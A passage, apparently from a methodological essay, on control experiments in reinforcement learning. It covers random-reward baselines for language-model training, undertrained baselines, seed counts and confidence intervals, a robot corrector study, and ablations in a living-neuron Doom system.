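| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Separate networks for message and action | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

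Scrambling the messages barely changed the link between message and action. The reward also stayed the same within the margin of error, so the real messages gave these agents no detectable benefit.

The link comes from the layers that the action and message outputs share. The action output can only separate situations with straight boundaries in the last hidden layer, so training moves situations that call for different actions apart in that layer. The message output uses the same layer, so its messages also tend to differ between those situations, even if its weights are random.

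Suppose the layer holds a single number h, which is +1 before action A and −1 before action B. The message output sends "x" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wh)), where w is an untrained weight. If w is 2, the agent sends "x" 88% of the time before A and 12% of the time before B. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is 0.33. It would be zero only if w were 0. When Lowe and colleagues gave the message its own network, speaker consistency in the smallest games fell to 0.028.

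A link between the sender's messages and its actions is not evidence of communication if it is just as strong when nobody receives the messages. The situation determines both the message and the action, so they can be linked without any information reaching the listener. The agents also had little reason to listen. Other networks trained to predict an opponent's action were hardly less accurate without its message, because they could mostly predict the action from the payoffs. Real messages could still be valuable in games where the sender knows something that the listener cannot see.

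### Random rewards for language models

Replacing the reward itself gave a more surprising result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers questions and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The program is used only during training, so the control compares the test scores of models trained with different rewards, using the same test for all of them.

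In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, a common algorithm. Like AT-GRPO, it makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The researchers changed only the rule for giving rewards. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training.

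| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random coin-flip rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The checker's information added only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards. Without this control, the checker could easily have been credited with the whole gain.

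The pattern did not extend to other model families. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers. Llama3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse under spurious rewards, and the OLMo2 models improved significantly only when the reward was truly informative about the answer.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the Qwen gain to the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run any. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. At the original accuracy rates, that shift would raise the score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%, which would account for about half of the observed gain. The rest must come from other changes in behaviour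 or from the code becoming more reliable.

A simpler intervention supports the explanation. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

### Why would a coin flip favour a good habit?

On average, a coin flip rewards good and bad answers equally. Shao and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how much one update can change each token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Behaviour that is already common could grow at the expense of rare behaviour. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no robust improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

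Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. They also found gains in a stronger version of Llama, which suggests that the gains depend on how good the model already is.

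Their mathematical account of this is less convincing than the experiment. If n of G sampled answers are correct, they define the damage from random rewards as the credit that correct answers should have received minus the credit they did receive. Its average is

n(G − n)/G.

With G = 16 answers, of which n are correct, the damage is 4 if n is 8 and 1.75 if n is 14, but also 1.75 if n is only 2. Random rewards give correct answers zero credit on average for every n, so the damage equals the credit that an accurate checker would have given. The variance of the damage is n(G − n)/(4G), which helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their average accuracy should rise.

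A different explanation is contamination: the model saw the test questions in earlier training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem from a newer collection. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.

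Some of the gain may also reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply reduced the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent improvement only returned the model to its score without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the model's score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also note that the starting scores in this and similar papers differ from those in official or standardised evaluations. A random-reward control helps with this problem because both trained models have had the same chance to adapt to the test's format.

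Contamination and formatting cannot explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to test saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. Mid-training is a late stage of training that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts.

Neither kind of reward helped much near the start of the original training, where the mean gain was 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. The version from the end of the main training stage started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. Correct rewards still worked on the version from early in mid-training, and random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

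Four of the eight random-reward runs early in mid-training produced nearly all of that 26.8-point average gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. A single run with random rewards could therefore be misleading.

Mao and colleagues trained both versions on identical stored answers with identical random rewards to check whether the quality of the sampled answers explained the difference. When trained on the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When trained on the later version's answers, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The starting model itself must therefore affect how much it gains.

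The prompt also affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of these gains as an open question, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

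### Interpreting a gain under random rewards

If a model improves when trained on random rewards, it can make that gain without being told which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is independent of the question, the answer and the earlier training, it carries no information about correctness, and changing the answer key would not change the training process.

The proof also requires that nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop or which run to keep. An average over all runs meets that condition, but the 68.5% figure does not, because choosing the best of 32 runs requires knowing which answers were right.

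OLMo-2 at the end of its main training scored about 75 points higher with correct rewards than with random ones, so the gain from random rewards does not show that correct rewards are useless. The two kinds of training may also work differently. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first used more code and then less, as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. The 29.1 points gained from correct rewards may therefore not include all of the 21.4 points gained from random ones, because correct rewards could partly replace that gain with a different one.

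The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running such baselines as a diagnostic and testing several model families. Both are needed because the same control would have made the checker look almost unnecessary with Qwen2.5-Math but essential with OLMo2.

### Random prediction targets

Earlier work on game-playing agents found that random training signals other than rewards can also be useful. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction a network makes during training, such as how part of the screen will change. The agent doesn't need the prediction to choose its actions, but training on it shapes the internal features that the policy uses.

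In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021), Zheng and colleagues trained agents to predict randomly chosen features of future observations after randomly chosen sequences of actions. In Atari games and a set of three-dimensional tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents with carefully designed auxiliary tasks. In *On the Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021), Lyle and colleagues analysed how auxiliary tasks shape an agent's features and argued that random targets can help when rewards are rare.

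The researchers chose these prediction targets at random, but the correct predictions still depended on what happened in the game, so the agent could learn about the game from them. If a designed task does no better than these random targets, the designer's choice of target added little, but predicting something about the game may still have helped a great deal. Testing whether it helped would require targets unrelated to the game.

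An untrained network in place of a planner would give random-looking outputs, but they would still vary with the situation, and an agent could learn to use them. Dai and colleagues' robots kept working with an untrained memory layer for a similar reason. To ensure that a random component gives the agent no information about the situation, the experimenter must draw its outputs independently of what the agent observes.

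### A robot's monitor and training data

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, applied placebo controls to a system that rescues a robot when it gets stuck. The robot's main policy, π0.5, turns camera images and instructions into movements, and its weights stayed fixed. When a monitor flagged stalled motion, a small network called the corrector took over for 40 steps and then returned control to π0.5.

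The corrector had learned from rescues by a planner with full access to the simulator. A selection step replayed each rescue to check that it worked and that the robot would probably have failed without it. Of 175 rescues from three tasks, 87 passed.

The researchers first needed a placebo for the rescue as a whole, because the main policy acts partly at random and can succeed on a second attempt by luck. In a task that involved hitting a block with a hammer, 63.5% of failed attempts succeeded when rerun with the corrector, but 43.2% succeeded when simply rerun. About two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. The corrector also spoiled fewer successful attempts than a plain rerun did, 29.1% against 36.8%. With a normal success rate of 54%, the net gain was

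0.46 × 20.4 + 0.54 × 7.6 = 13.5 points,

with a 95% interval from 9.4 to 17.7. On the other three tasks, Sheng and colleagues detected no gain.

Interrupting the robot was not enough to produce this gain. Pausing the arm or taking over with the same fixed action every time changed success on the hammer task by less than two points. But a simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position did about as well as the corrector, raising success by 15.3 points when a timer triggered it.

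They then replaced individual parts of the system. A timer that triggered the corrector at a fixed step replaced the monitor, and 87 rescues drawn at random from the 175 replaced the selected ones. The random draws isolate the effect of selection because the corrector still trains on the same number of rescues. The table gives the change in success relative to the version with the monitor and the selected rescues, with 95% intervals.

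| Replacement | Hammer task (points) | Three tasks pooled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Timer for monitor | −2.0 (−6.8 to 2.9) | −2.2 (−4.6 to 0.3) |
| Random rescues, first draw | −4.2 (−9.3 to 0.9) | −2.5 (−5.1 to 0.1) |
| Random rescues, second draw | 0.3 (−4.3 to 4.9) | −1.8 (−4.3 to 0.7) |

Sheng and colleagues set an equivalence margin of five points for the pooled result before the tests. All three replacements passed, because their 90% intervals lay between −5 and 5. However, the 90% intervals for the timer and the first random draw also excluded zero. Narrowing the published 95% intervals by the usual factor for a normal distribution gives roughly −4.2 to −0.1 for the timer and −4.7 to −0.3 for the first draw.

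The results are consistent, since a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin. The evidence suggests that both replacements made the system slightly worse, by less than five points. Sheng and colleagues therefore avoid describing these results as "no effect".

Five points is a wide margin for a system whose only clear gain is 13.5 points, and pooling the tasks can hide a larger loss on one of them. If selection added nine points on the hammer task and nothing on the other two, the pooled loss from removing it would be three points, which could pass. On the hammer task alone, the interval for the first random draw includes a loss of 9.3 points, which would be most of the corrector's benefit. The two random draws also differed by 4.5 points on that task, so a single draw would be a poor basis for a conclusion about selection.

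The timer is a weaker placebo than the random draws because it keeps some of the monitor's information. Sheng and colleagues set it to go off 20% later than the time by which three quarters of successful attempts had finished, so an attempt still running then is already likely to fail. The comparison therefore suggests that watching the robot's motion adds little to knowing how long it has been working. Triggering the rescue at random moments would test whether its timing matters at all.

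## Baselines that have not finished learning

J(off, off) and J(random, random) both come from new agents, so they measure what the learning method can achieve only if those agents have finished learning. Often they have not, and the most obvious reason is the computing time that training takes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) puts the time for five runs on each of some 50 Atari games at more than 1,000 days on one GPU. An experimenter who has spent that long training the full agent may not want to spend it again on a baseline that is expected to do worse.

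The baseline may also need more training than the full agent. In a task with sparse reward, an agent earns nothing until it has completed a long series of correct actions, and random exploration rarely completes one. Its return can stay flat for most of the run until it finds a behaviour that works. A planner or helper may guide the agent, so removing it can delay learning far more than it lowers the final return.

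A baseline that inherits the full agent's settings may learn slowly, and its training may end as soon as the full agent's learning curve levels off. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show how misleading inherited settings can be. They ran DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simulated moon landing with settings tuned for a different task. It performed far worse than a simple alternative, but improved greatly after retuning.

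### The bias from stopping early

Let J_T be an agent's average return after a training budget T, and J_∞ the value at which it would eventually settle. The improvement the agent still has to make is e = J_∞ − J_T. Writing this for both agents and subtracting gives

J_T(on, on) − J_T(off, off) = [J_∞(on, on) − J_∞(off, off)] + e(without) − e(with).

If training stops before both agents have finished learning, the measured gap between them is the final gap plus the baseline's remaining improvement, minus the remaining improvement of the agent with the component. A baseline that has more left to learn therefore makes the component look more valuable than it is.

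In the two-door task, the final gap is 0.2. A new agent without the helper is likely to be slow to learn to look, because looking helps only once the agent can use what it sees. If it looks and then opens the correct door with probability q, it earns q − 0.2. At first q is 0.5, so looking earns 0.3, while guessing earns 0.5. Looking is better only when q exceeds 0.7, and until then training discourages it. While the agent guesses, e(without) is 0.3, and the measured gap is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

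Suppose that each agent discovers looking at a random moment, after 10,000 episodes on average, and then jumps straight from 0.5 to 0.8. If discovery is equally likely at every moment, the average return over many seeds is

J_T(off, off) = 0.8 − 0.3 × exp(−T/10,000).

The full agent learns to follow the signal quickly and earns 1.0 throughout the table.

| Training episodes | Seeds that have discovered looking | Average return without helper | Measured gap |
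|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The average learning curve rises smoothly, but no individual agent's curve does. After 1,000 episodes, there is a 61% chance that agents trained from five separate seeds are all still guessing. The experimenter would then see five flat curves at 0.5 and could easily mistake their agreement for convergence.

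The bias reverses when the full agent has not finished learning. Suppose the baseline has learned to look, but the full agent has not yet learned what the helper's signals mean, so it guesses. Then e(with) is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which makes a useful helper appear harmful. If both agents are still guessing, the gap is zero.

Comparisons that end too early are especially likely to undervalue components that slow learning but raise the final return. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and limited how much text a model could write per problem. Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, so a short comparison would have favoured the lower limit.

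Giving two agents equal training budgets does not remove the bias unless both have the same amount of improvement left. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of methods for robust control, gives methods based on the SAC algorithm a million environment steps and those based on the PPO algorithm two million, since PPO generally needs more experience to reach the same stage. Its training curves show that PPO was still improving during the second million steps, which justifies the extra budget but does not show that PPO had finished learning by the end.

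### What an unfinished baseline can still establish

If an agent earns 0.7 without the component, then 0.7 is achievable without it, even if the agent had more to learn. An unfinished baseline therefore sets a lower limit, apart from sampling error, on what is possible without the component. If the full agent has converged, the measured gap is also an upper limit on the final gap. In the two-door task, the early reading of 0.5 correctly implies that the helper is worth at most 0.5 to a designer.

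If a baseline already matches the full agent, the component is not necessary for that level of return. More training cannot weaken this conclusion, because the experimenter can keep the agent that reached that return. An equivalence test should confirm the match, because two noisy averages can agree by chance.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a comparison of two ways to train language models on mathematics, applies the same reasoning to unfinished answers. On 13% of the hardest problems, some of its models ran out of space before finishing an answer, so the paper treats their scores on those problems as lower limits.

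If the baseline scores lower than the agent with the component, the component may raise the final return or may only speed up learning. *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example where both are plausible. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard method took about 2,000 more steps to reach the score the new method had at step 4,000. A comparison at step 4,000 would have shown a clear advantage for the new method, but the standard method came close to it late in training, and the paper concludes that part of the benefit is speed. With a tighter limit on answer length, the standard method's score declined late in training, so the size of the gap there depends on when training stops.

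Setting an upper limit on what an agent can achieve without the component requires an argument about the task, because failed training runs cannot establish one, however many there are. Ask-to-Act allows such an argument, since its silent robot could only guess which object the user wanted.

Training can also make an agent worse. *DynamAuction* (2026), a simulated advertising auction, extended PPO's training from 5 million steps to 50 million to check whether training had stopped too early. One seed's test reward fell from 3.59 at 5 million steps to 3.31 at 10 million and 2.61 at 50 million. In such a run, e is negative at the peak, and the final agent gives a weaker lower limit than an earlier one.

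The experimenter should save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's weights at different stages of training, and use the best. For both agents, the experimenter should choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and measure its performance on another. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL, an Atari method, appeared to beat an older one called DER partly because CURL's score involved taking a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, its result was far above CURL's published one.

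### Why tests on one trained agent escape the problem

The removal and randomisation tests avoid this bias because they involve no second learner that could be undertrained. They measure how much an agent relies on the component now, whether or not the agent would have improved with more training.

That result applies only to the checkpoint tested. Early in training, an agent in the two-door task may ignore the signal and guess, so randomising the signal does not lower its score. Once the agent has learned to follow the signal, randomising it lowers the score by 0.5. Reliance can also fall over time. An operator should test the checkpoint that will be used, and repeat the test after any further training. Testing a series of saved checkpoints takes little extra computation and shows whether reliance is growing or shrinking.

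### When the ranking depends on the budget

Khatri and colleagues give the clearest account of how two methods can differ in speed, in final score, or in both. They model a language model's pass rate R after an amount of compute C as

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B],

where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The improvement still to come is then

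e(C) = (A − R₀) / [1 + (C/C_mid)^B].

Suppose two agents both have 40 points to gain and B = 2, but C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours with a component and 3,000 without it. After 3,000 GPU-hours, the full agent has 4 points left to gain and the baseline has 20, so the component appears to add 16 points. After 30,000 GPU-hours, the difference is only about 0.4 points, because the component speeds up learning but doesn't raise the final score.

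Khatri and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They started from their final training recipe, ScaleRL, reversed one design choice at a time, and retrained for 16,000 GPU-hours each time. These choices concern the training method rather than parts of an agent, but each run is still a retraining baseline. Most variants approached a similar performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they learned.

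Three repeated runs of the full recipe suggested a margin of about ±0.02 for the ceiling, so smaller differences in final score are indistinguishable from noise. To compare speeds, the researchers then refitted every curve with the same average ceiling, which turns any small but real difference in ceiling into an apparent difference in speed. How much a choice mattered also depended on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an earlier version, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference.

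Changing the training budget can reverse a ranking. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, training on small batches of problems sometimes looked better at first, but larger batches overtook it as compute grew. Patterson and colleagues report that shortening Atari experiments greatly changes which algorithms perform best. They suggest that the short version of the benchmark, with 100,000 steps instead of the usual 200 million, may favour agents that learn aggressively.

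The reversal can also make a well-known algorithm from longer experiments a weak baseline when there is little data. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) criticises studies of learning from little data for comparing new methods with an algorithm that excelled when data were plentiful. It found experimentally that performance with plentiful data does not reliably carry over to little data.

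*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) covers agents that learn entirely from recorded data. The preferable algorithm often depended on how many of the trained policies the experimenter could try in the real environment before choosing one.

A designer with a fixed training budget should use the result at that budget, and may reasonably include a component that only speeds up learning. To support the claim that the task *requires* the component, a paper needs results at several budgets, ideally with the performance gap between agents with and without the component levelling off above zero.

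### Checking whether training has finished

The simplest way to check whether a baseline has finished learning is to plot its full learning curve. Patterson and colleagues advise treating a curve that is still rising as evidence about early learning, and one that has been flat for many steps as evidence about final performance. One of their examples shows why the flat part must be long. An agent in a maze found the goal by chance within 200 steps, then spent so long on its second episode that its return stayed at almost zero. The return eventually reached about 0.85, close to the best possible. A researcher who stopped the run during the flat stretch would have concluded that the agent could not learn the maze.

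Running the baseline for twice as long is a stronger check. For each seed, the experimenter subtracts the return at T from the return at 2T, and calls training finished only if the confidence interval for the average improvement lies below a margin fixed beforehand. This works well when learning is slow and steady, but badly when it depends on sudden discoveries. If the two-door experimenter extended ten runs from 1,000 episodes to 2,000, there would be a 41% chance that no seed discovered looking in the second half, even though average return could still rise by about 0.25.

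Longer runs also help distinguish slow learning from broken learning. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trained a network to plan short tours of 100 cities. With one common method, the average tour length fell from about 52 to 9.8 in the first pass of training, then climbed back to 52 when the method switched to a noisier reference score for judging tours. A run eight times longer did not recover, so the failure was not just a result of stopping early. The paper also concludes that the settings did not cause the failure, since it occurred with both seeds. The evidence does not establish this, because testing it would require a run with different settings, such as a longer first phase.

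Another option is to fit a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolate. Khatri and colleagues predicted performance at 16,000 GPU-hours from the first 8,000, and at 100,000 from the first 50,000, and both predictions were close. But doubling the range is a modest extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to its training runs, one that levels off and one that rises without limit, and both matched the observed range well. A good fit therefore does not establish that a ceiling exists, or where it would be.

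Experimenters can avoid the ceiling by measuring the time to reach a fixed score. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested whether sending an agent back to its starting point at random moments speeds up learning. It used a grid maze whose shortest route took 40 steps, recorded when an agent's typical route first came within 10% of that length, and compared median times over 2,048 matched seeds. Looser thresholds gave the same conclusions.

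That maze had a known best score. Without one, a threshold can be too easy to reach. *VRAIL* (2025), which adds a learned reward to DQN, counts a run as converged when its average reward stays above a set level. Under a similar rule with a level of 0.45, every guessing agent in the two-door task would count as converged. DQN reached VRAIL's level in 8 of 10 runs, and the simpler version of VRAIL reached it in all 10 but took slightly longer. Averaging only the successful runs would leave out DQN's two failures and make it look faster. The difference in failures is also weak evidence that VRAIL is more reliable, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance almost half the time if the methods were equally reliable.

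Restarts can expose a false plateau. The experimenter trains more seeds from scratch, or restarts a stalled agent with more exploration, and checks whether any run gets past the plateau. One such run is enough to show that the plateau was not the limit. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because after ten failures the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

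A more direct test of the plateau is to give a stalled agent a few demonstrations of a better behaviour. If an agent in the two-door task keeps looking once it has been shown how, its earlier problem was that it had not discovered this behaviour. However, the demonstrations change the learning method, so a score of 0.8 would show what an agent can achieve without the helper, not what it would have learned with the original method alone.

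Reference scores can reveal a very poor baseline early. Patterson and colleagues recommend including an agent that acts at random and, where possible, one with privileged information. Hill and colleagues' silent teams succeeded less often than random movement should, so they would have failed the comparison with a random agent.

### Weak baselines in language-model training

A similar problem affects language models, where the baseline is often the model before reinforcement learning. Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely discussed papers from 2025 and found that most had understated the baseline's score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the baseline did under a standard evaluation. The understated scores came from the prompts, sampling settings, limits on answer length and methods for extracting answers, rather than from too little training.

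If a test understates a model's score by m, the measured gain from training equals the true gain plus m(before) − m(after). Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, but it scored about 64% in other evaluations. Their reported gain of 21.4 points from training on random rewards would stand if their test understated the scores before and after training equally, but would shrink to between 6 and 7 points if it understated only the score before training.

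A reader raised essentially this objection in a comment on the forum version of the essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting all the models in one reliable setup would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader then revised their view to say that the papers give insufficient evidence for their conclusions. The essay can support that view, but it does not show that the gains were false.

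Some newer papers retrain their baselines instead of copying published scores. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrained its baselines for household and shopping tasks with the same script, settings and training budget as its own method, and notes that comparisons with the published scores also involve different training budgets. Retraining removes that bias, but the shared settings were those of the new method and may still favour it.

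Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, labels each ablation by how far it got, which is unusual. The experiments use a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching for information. Its reward combined correctness with a term for grounding answers in evidence and penalties for costly or redundant searches. Verma first changed the reward's overall structure, then tried to remove individual terms.

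| Change | How far the run got | Verma's label for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | Stopped around step 600, counted as done | Strong |
| Other terms no longer conditional on correctness | Done | Strong |
| No control on exploration | Done | Strong |
| Fixed weighting instead of adaptive | Done | Strong |
| No grounding reward | Ran out of memory around step 618 | Moderate |
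| No cost penalty | Paused around step 250 | Weak or pending |
| No redundancy penalty | Still queued | Pending |

Most papers would have omitted the last three rows or reported them as if they were complete. The labels still involve judgement. Verma counts the correctness-only run as finished because it collapsed, which is fair, though different settings might have prevented the collapse. "Moderate" seems generous for the grounding reward, because a run that stops when it runs out of memory may have been learning normally. Even if it was behind at step 618, the missing reward might only have delayed it.

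### Seeds, intervals and what they cannot fix

Even finished baselines differ from seed to seed. Suppose an experimenter trains ten seeds with a component and ten without it, and returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 6.7 points.

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors each way, or ±14 points. A measured gap of 10 points would therefore be compatible with any true effect from a 4-point reduction to a 24-point gain. Detecting a true gap of 10 points with 80% probability would take about 36 seeds per arm.

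Large, consistent gaps need fewer training runs to establish. *Is it RL or Data?* compared GRPO with a carefully tuned alternative that trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. GRPO led by 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points in three pairs of runs. With three pairs, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, but the leads are so similar that it runs only from about 8.4 to 13.3 points. That interval covers variation between training runs on one set of 300 problems. On a harder set of 200, the lead was 3.0 points and the published interval included zero.

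Agarwal and colleagues argue that papers should report such intervals instead of averages alone. They found that papers typically used three to ten runs per task, whereas reliable comparisons of median scores on the short Atari benchmark required 50 to 100. For results across several tasks, they recommend a stratified bootstrap. For each task, the experimenter draws a new set of runs at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and then recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. These intervals tend to be too narrow with only three runs per task.

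They advise against significance tests because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show the size of the difference, and readers often take a failed test as proof of no effect. Patterson and colleagues also prefer intervals and recommend calculating one for the difference between two agents that trained from the same starting situations. They consider five runs almost always too few for strong claims, and 30 sometimes too few.

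Rare failures can make results from a small sample misleading. In one task, about 5% of DQN agents performed terribly, and a sample of ten had a 60% chance of including none of them. Without those agents, the sample's average was too high and its interval too narrow.

The two groups differ over how to treat such failures. Agarwal and colleagues favour the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, because a few extreme scores cannot distort it. Patterson and colleagues warn that for a single task this may discard the failures that matter. They are right when a baseline must discover a behaviour. After 20,000 episodes of the two-door task, 14% of agents are still guessing, but with many seeds the interquartile mean would be 0.80, as if every agent had learned to look. Plotting every run separately would show which agents are still guessing.

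A trained agent's score also varies when the same test is repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. A given agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs, even when the model was set to always pick its most probable next word. They recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs the experiment needs.

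None of these methods corrects for stopping training early, because adding seeds only narrows the interval around a biased value. With a total of 100,000 training episodes for the two-door baseline, training 100 seeds for 1,000 episodes each would give a gap of about 0.47, with a standard error of 0.01. Training five seeds for 20,000 episodes each would give a gap of about 0.24, with a standard error of 0.05. The second estimate is less precise but much closer to the true gap of 0.2.

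## The controls applied to living neurons that play Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs, an Australian company that builds computers around living cells, released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. The company grows the neurons from stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes and sells the unit as the CL1. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, connected the neurons to the game in about a week for a hackathon and published the code. The neuron culture is the auxiliary component in this system, but the software around it can also learn.

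### From the screen to the neurons and back

Cole, in *doom-neuron*, describes a loop that repeats several times a second:

1. A program on an ordinary computer reads the game's screen and measures the distance to the walls in 12 directions.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns this into stimulation settings, such as the frequency and strength of the pulses for each group of electrodes.
3. The CL1 delivers the pulses to the neurons.
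4. The neurons fire spikes, which are brief electrical pulses of their own, and the CL1 counts them in each group of electrodes.
5. A second network, the decoder, turns the counts into an action such as moving, turning or shooting.
6. The game returns a reward. The software uses it to adjust both networks, and the neurons receive feedback stimulation that depends on it.

The hardware is fast enough for this. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CL1 samples its electrodes 25,000 times a second and can start a pulse 80 to 120 microseconds after a command.

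The training algorithm, PPO, tries varied stimulation and makes the patterns that preceded higher rewards more likely. It works this way because living cells produce the spikes, so it cannot calculate how a small change in stimulation would change them.

The encoder, the decoder and the connections between the neurons can all change during training. If the agent improves, the software may have learned the game while the neurons contributed nothing. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, raised this worry by quoting Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", the part of a network that chooses actions. In Cole's notes, the remark is about an optional decoder, which has an extra layer and is more complex than the default. Cole adds that random spikes from the simulator may have caused the problem.

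### What the zero and random modes can show

The default decoder gives each action k a score

score_k = Σ W_ki s_i + b_k,

summed over the electrode groups i, where s_i is a group's spike count, W_ki is a trained weight and b_k is a bias, a constant preference for the action. Cole fixed every bias at zero so that the decoder could not learn to favour an action regardless of the spikes.

The code also has two ablation modes. The zero mode replaces every spike count with 0, and the random mode replaces each one with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Cole reports that neither produced any learning, while real spikes made a noticeable difference. The project's notes don't include rewards, learning curves or the number of runs, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the difference was.

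In the zero mode, if every s_i and every b_k is 0, all the actions score 0 whatever the weights are. The weights cannot change either, because the adjustment to W_ki is proportional to s_i. As long as the decoder has no other input, the agent would fail to learn even if the neurons were useless. The zero mode is a useful check that the code has no hidden route around the spikes, but it is not a fair J(off, off) because the software cannot play at all in this mode. A proper retraining baseline would let it play without the neurons.

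The random mode lets the decoder learn a little more, because the random numbers average 0.5. The average score of action k is therefore half the sum of its weights, which acts like the bias that Cole removed. The decoder can learn to prefer turning left, for example, but not when to do so. Real spike counts are whole numbers that come in bursts, so the random mode also changes their scale and their pattern over time, which replaying real spikes would avoid.

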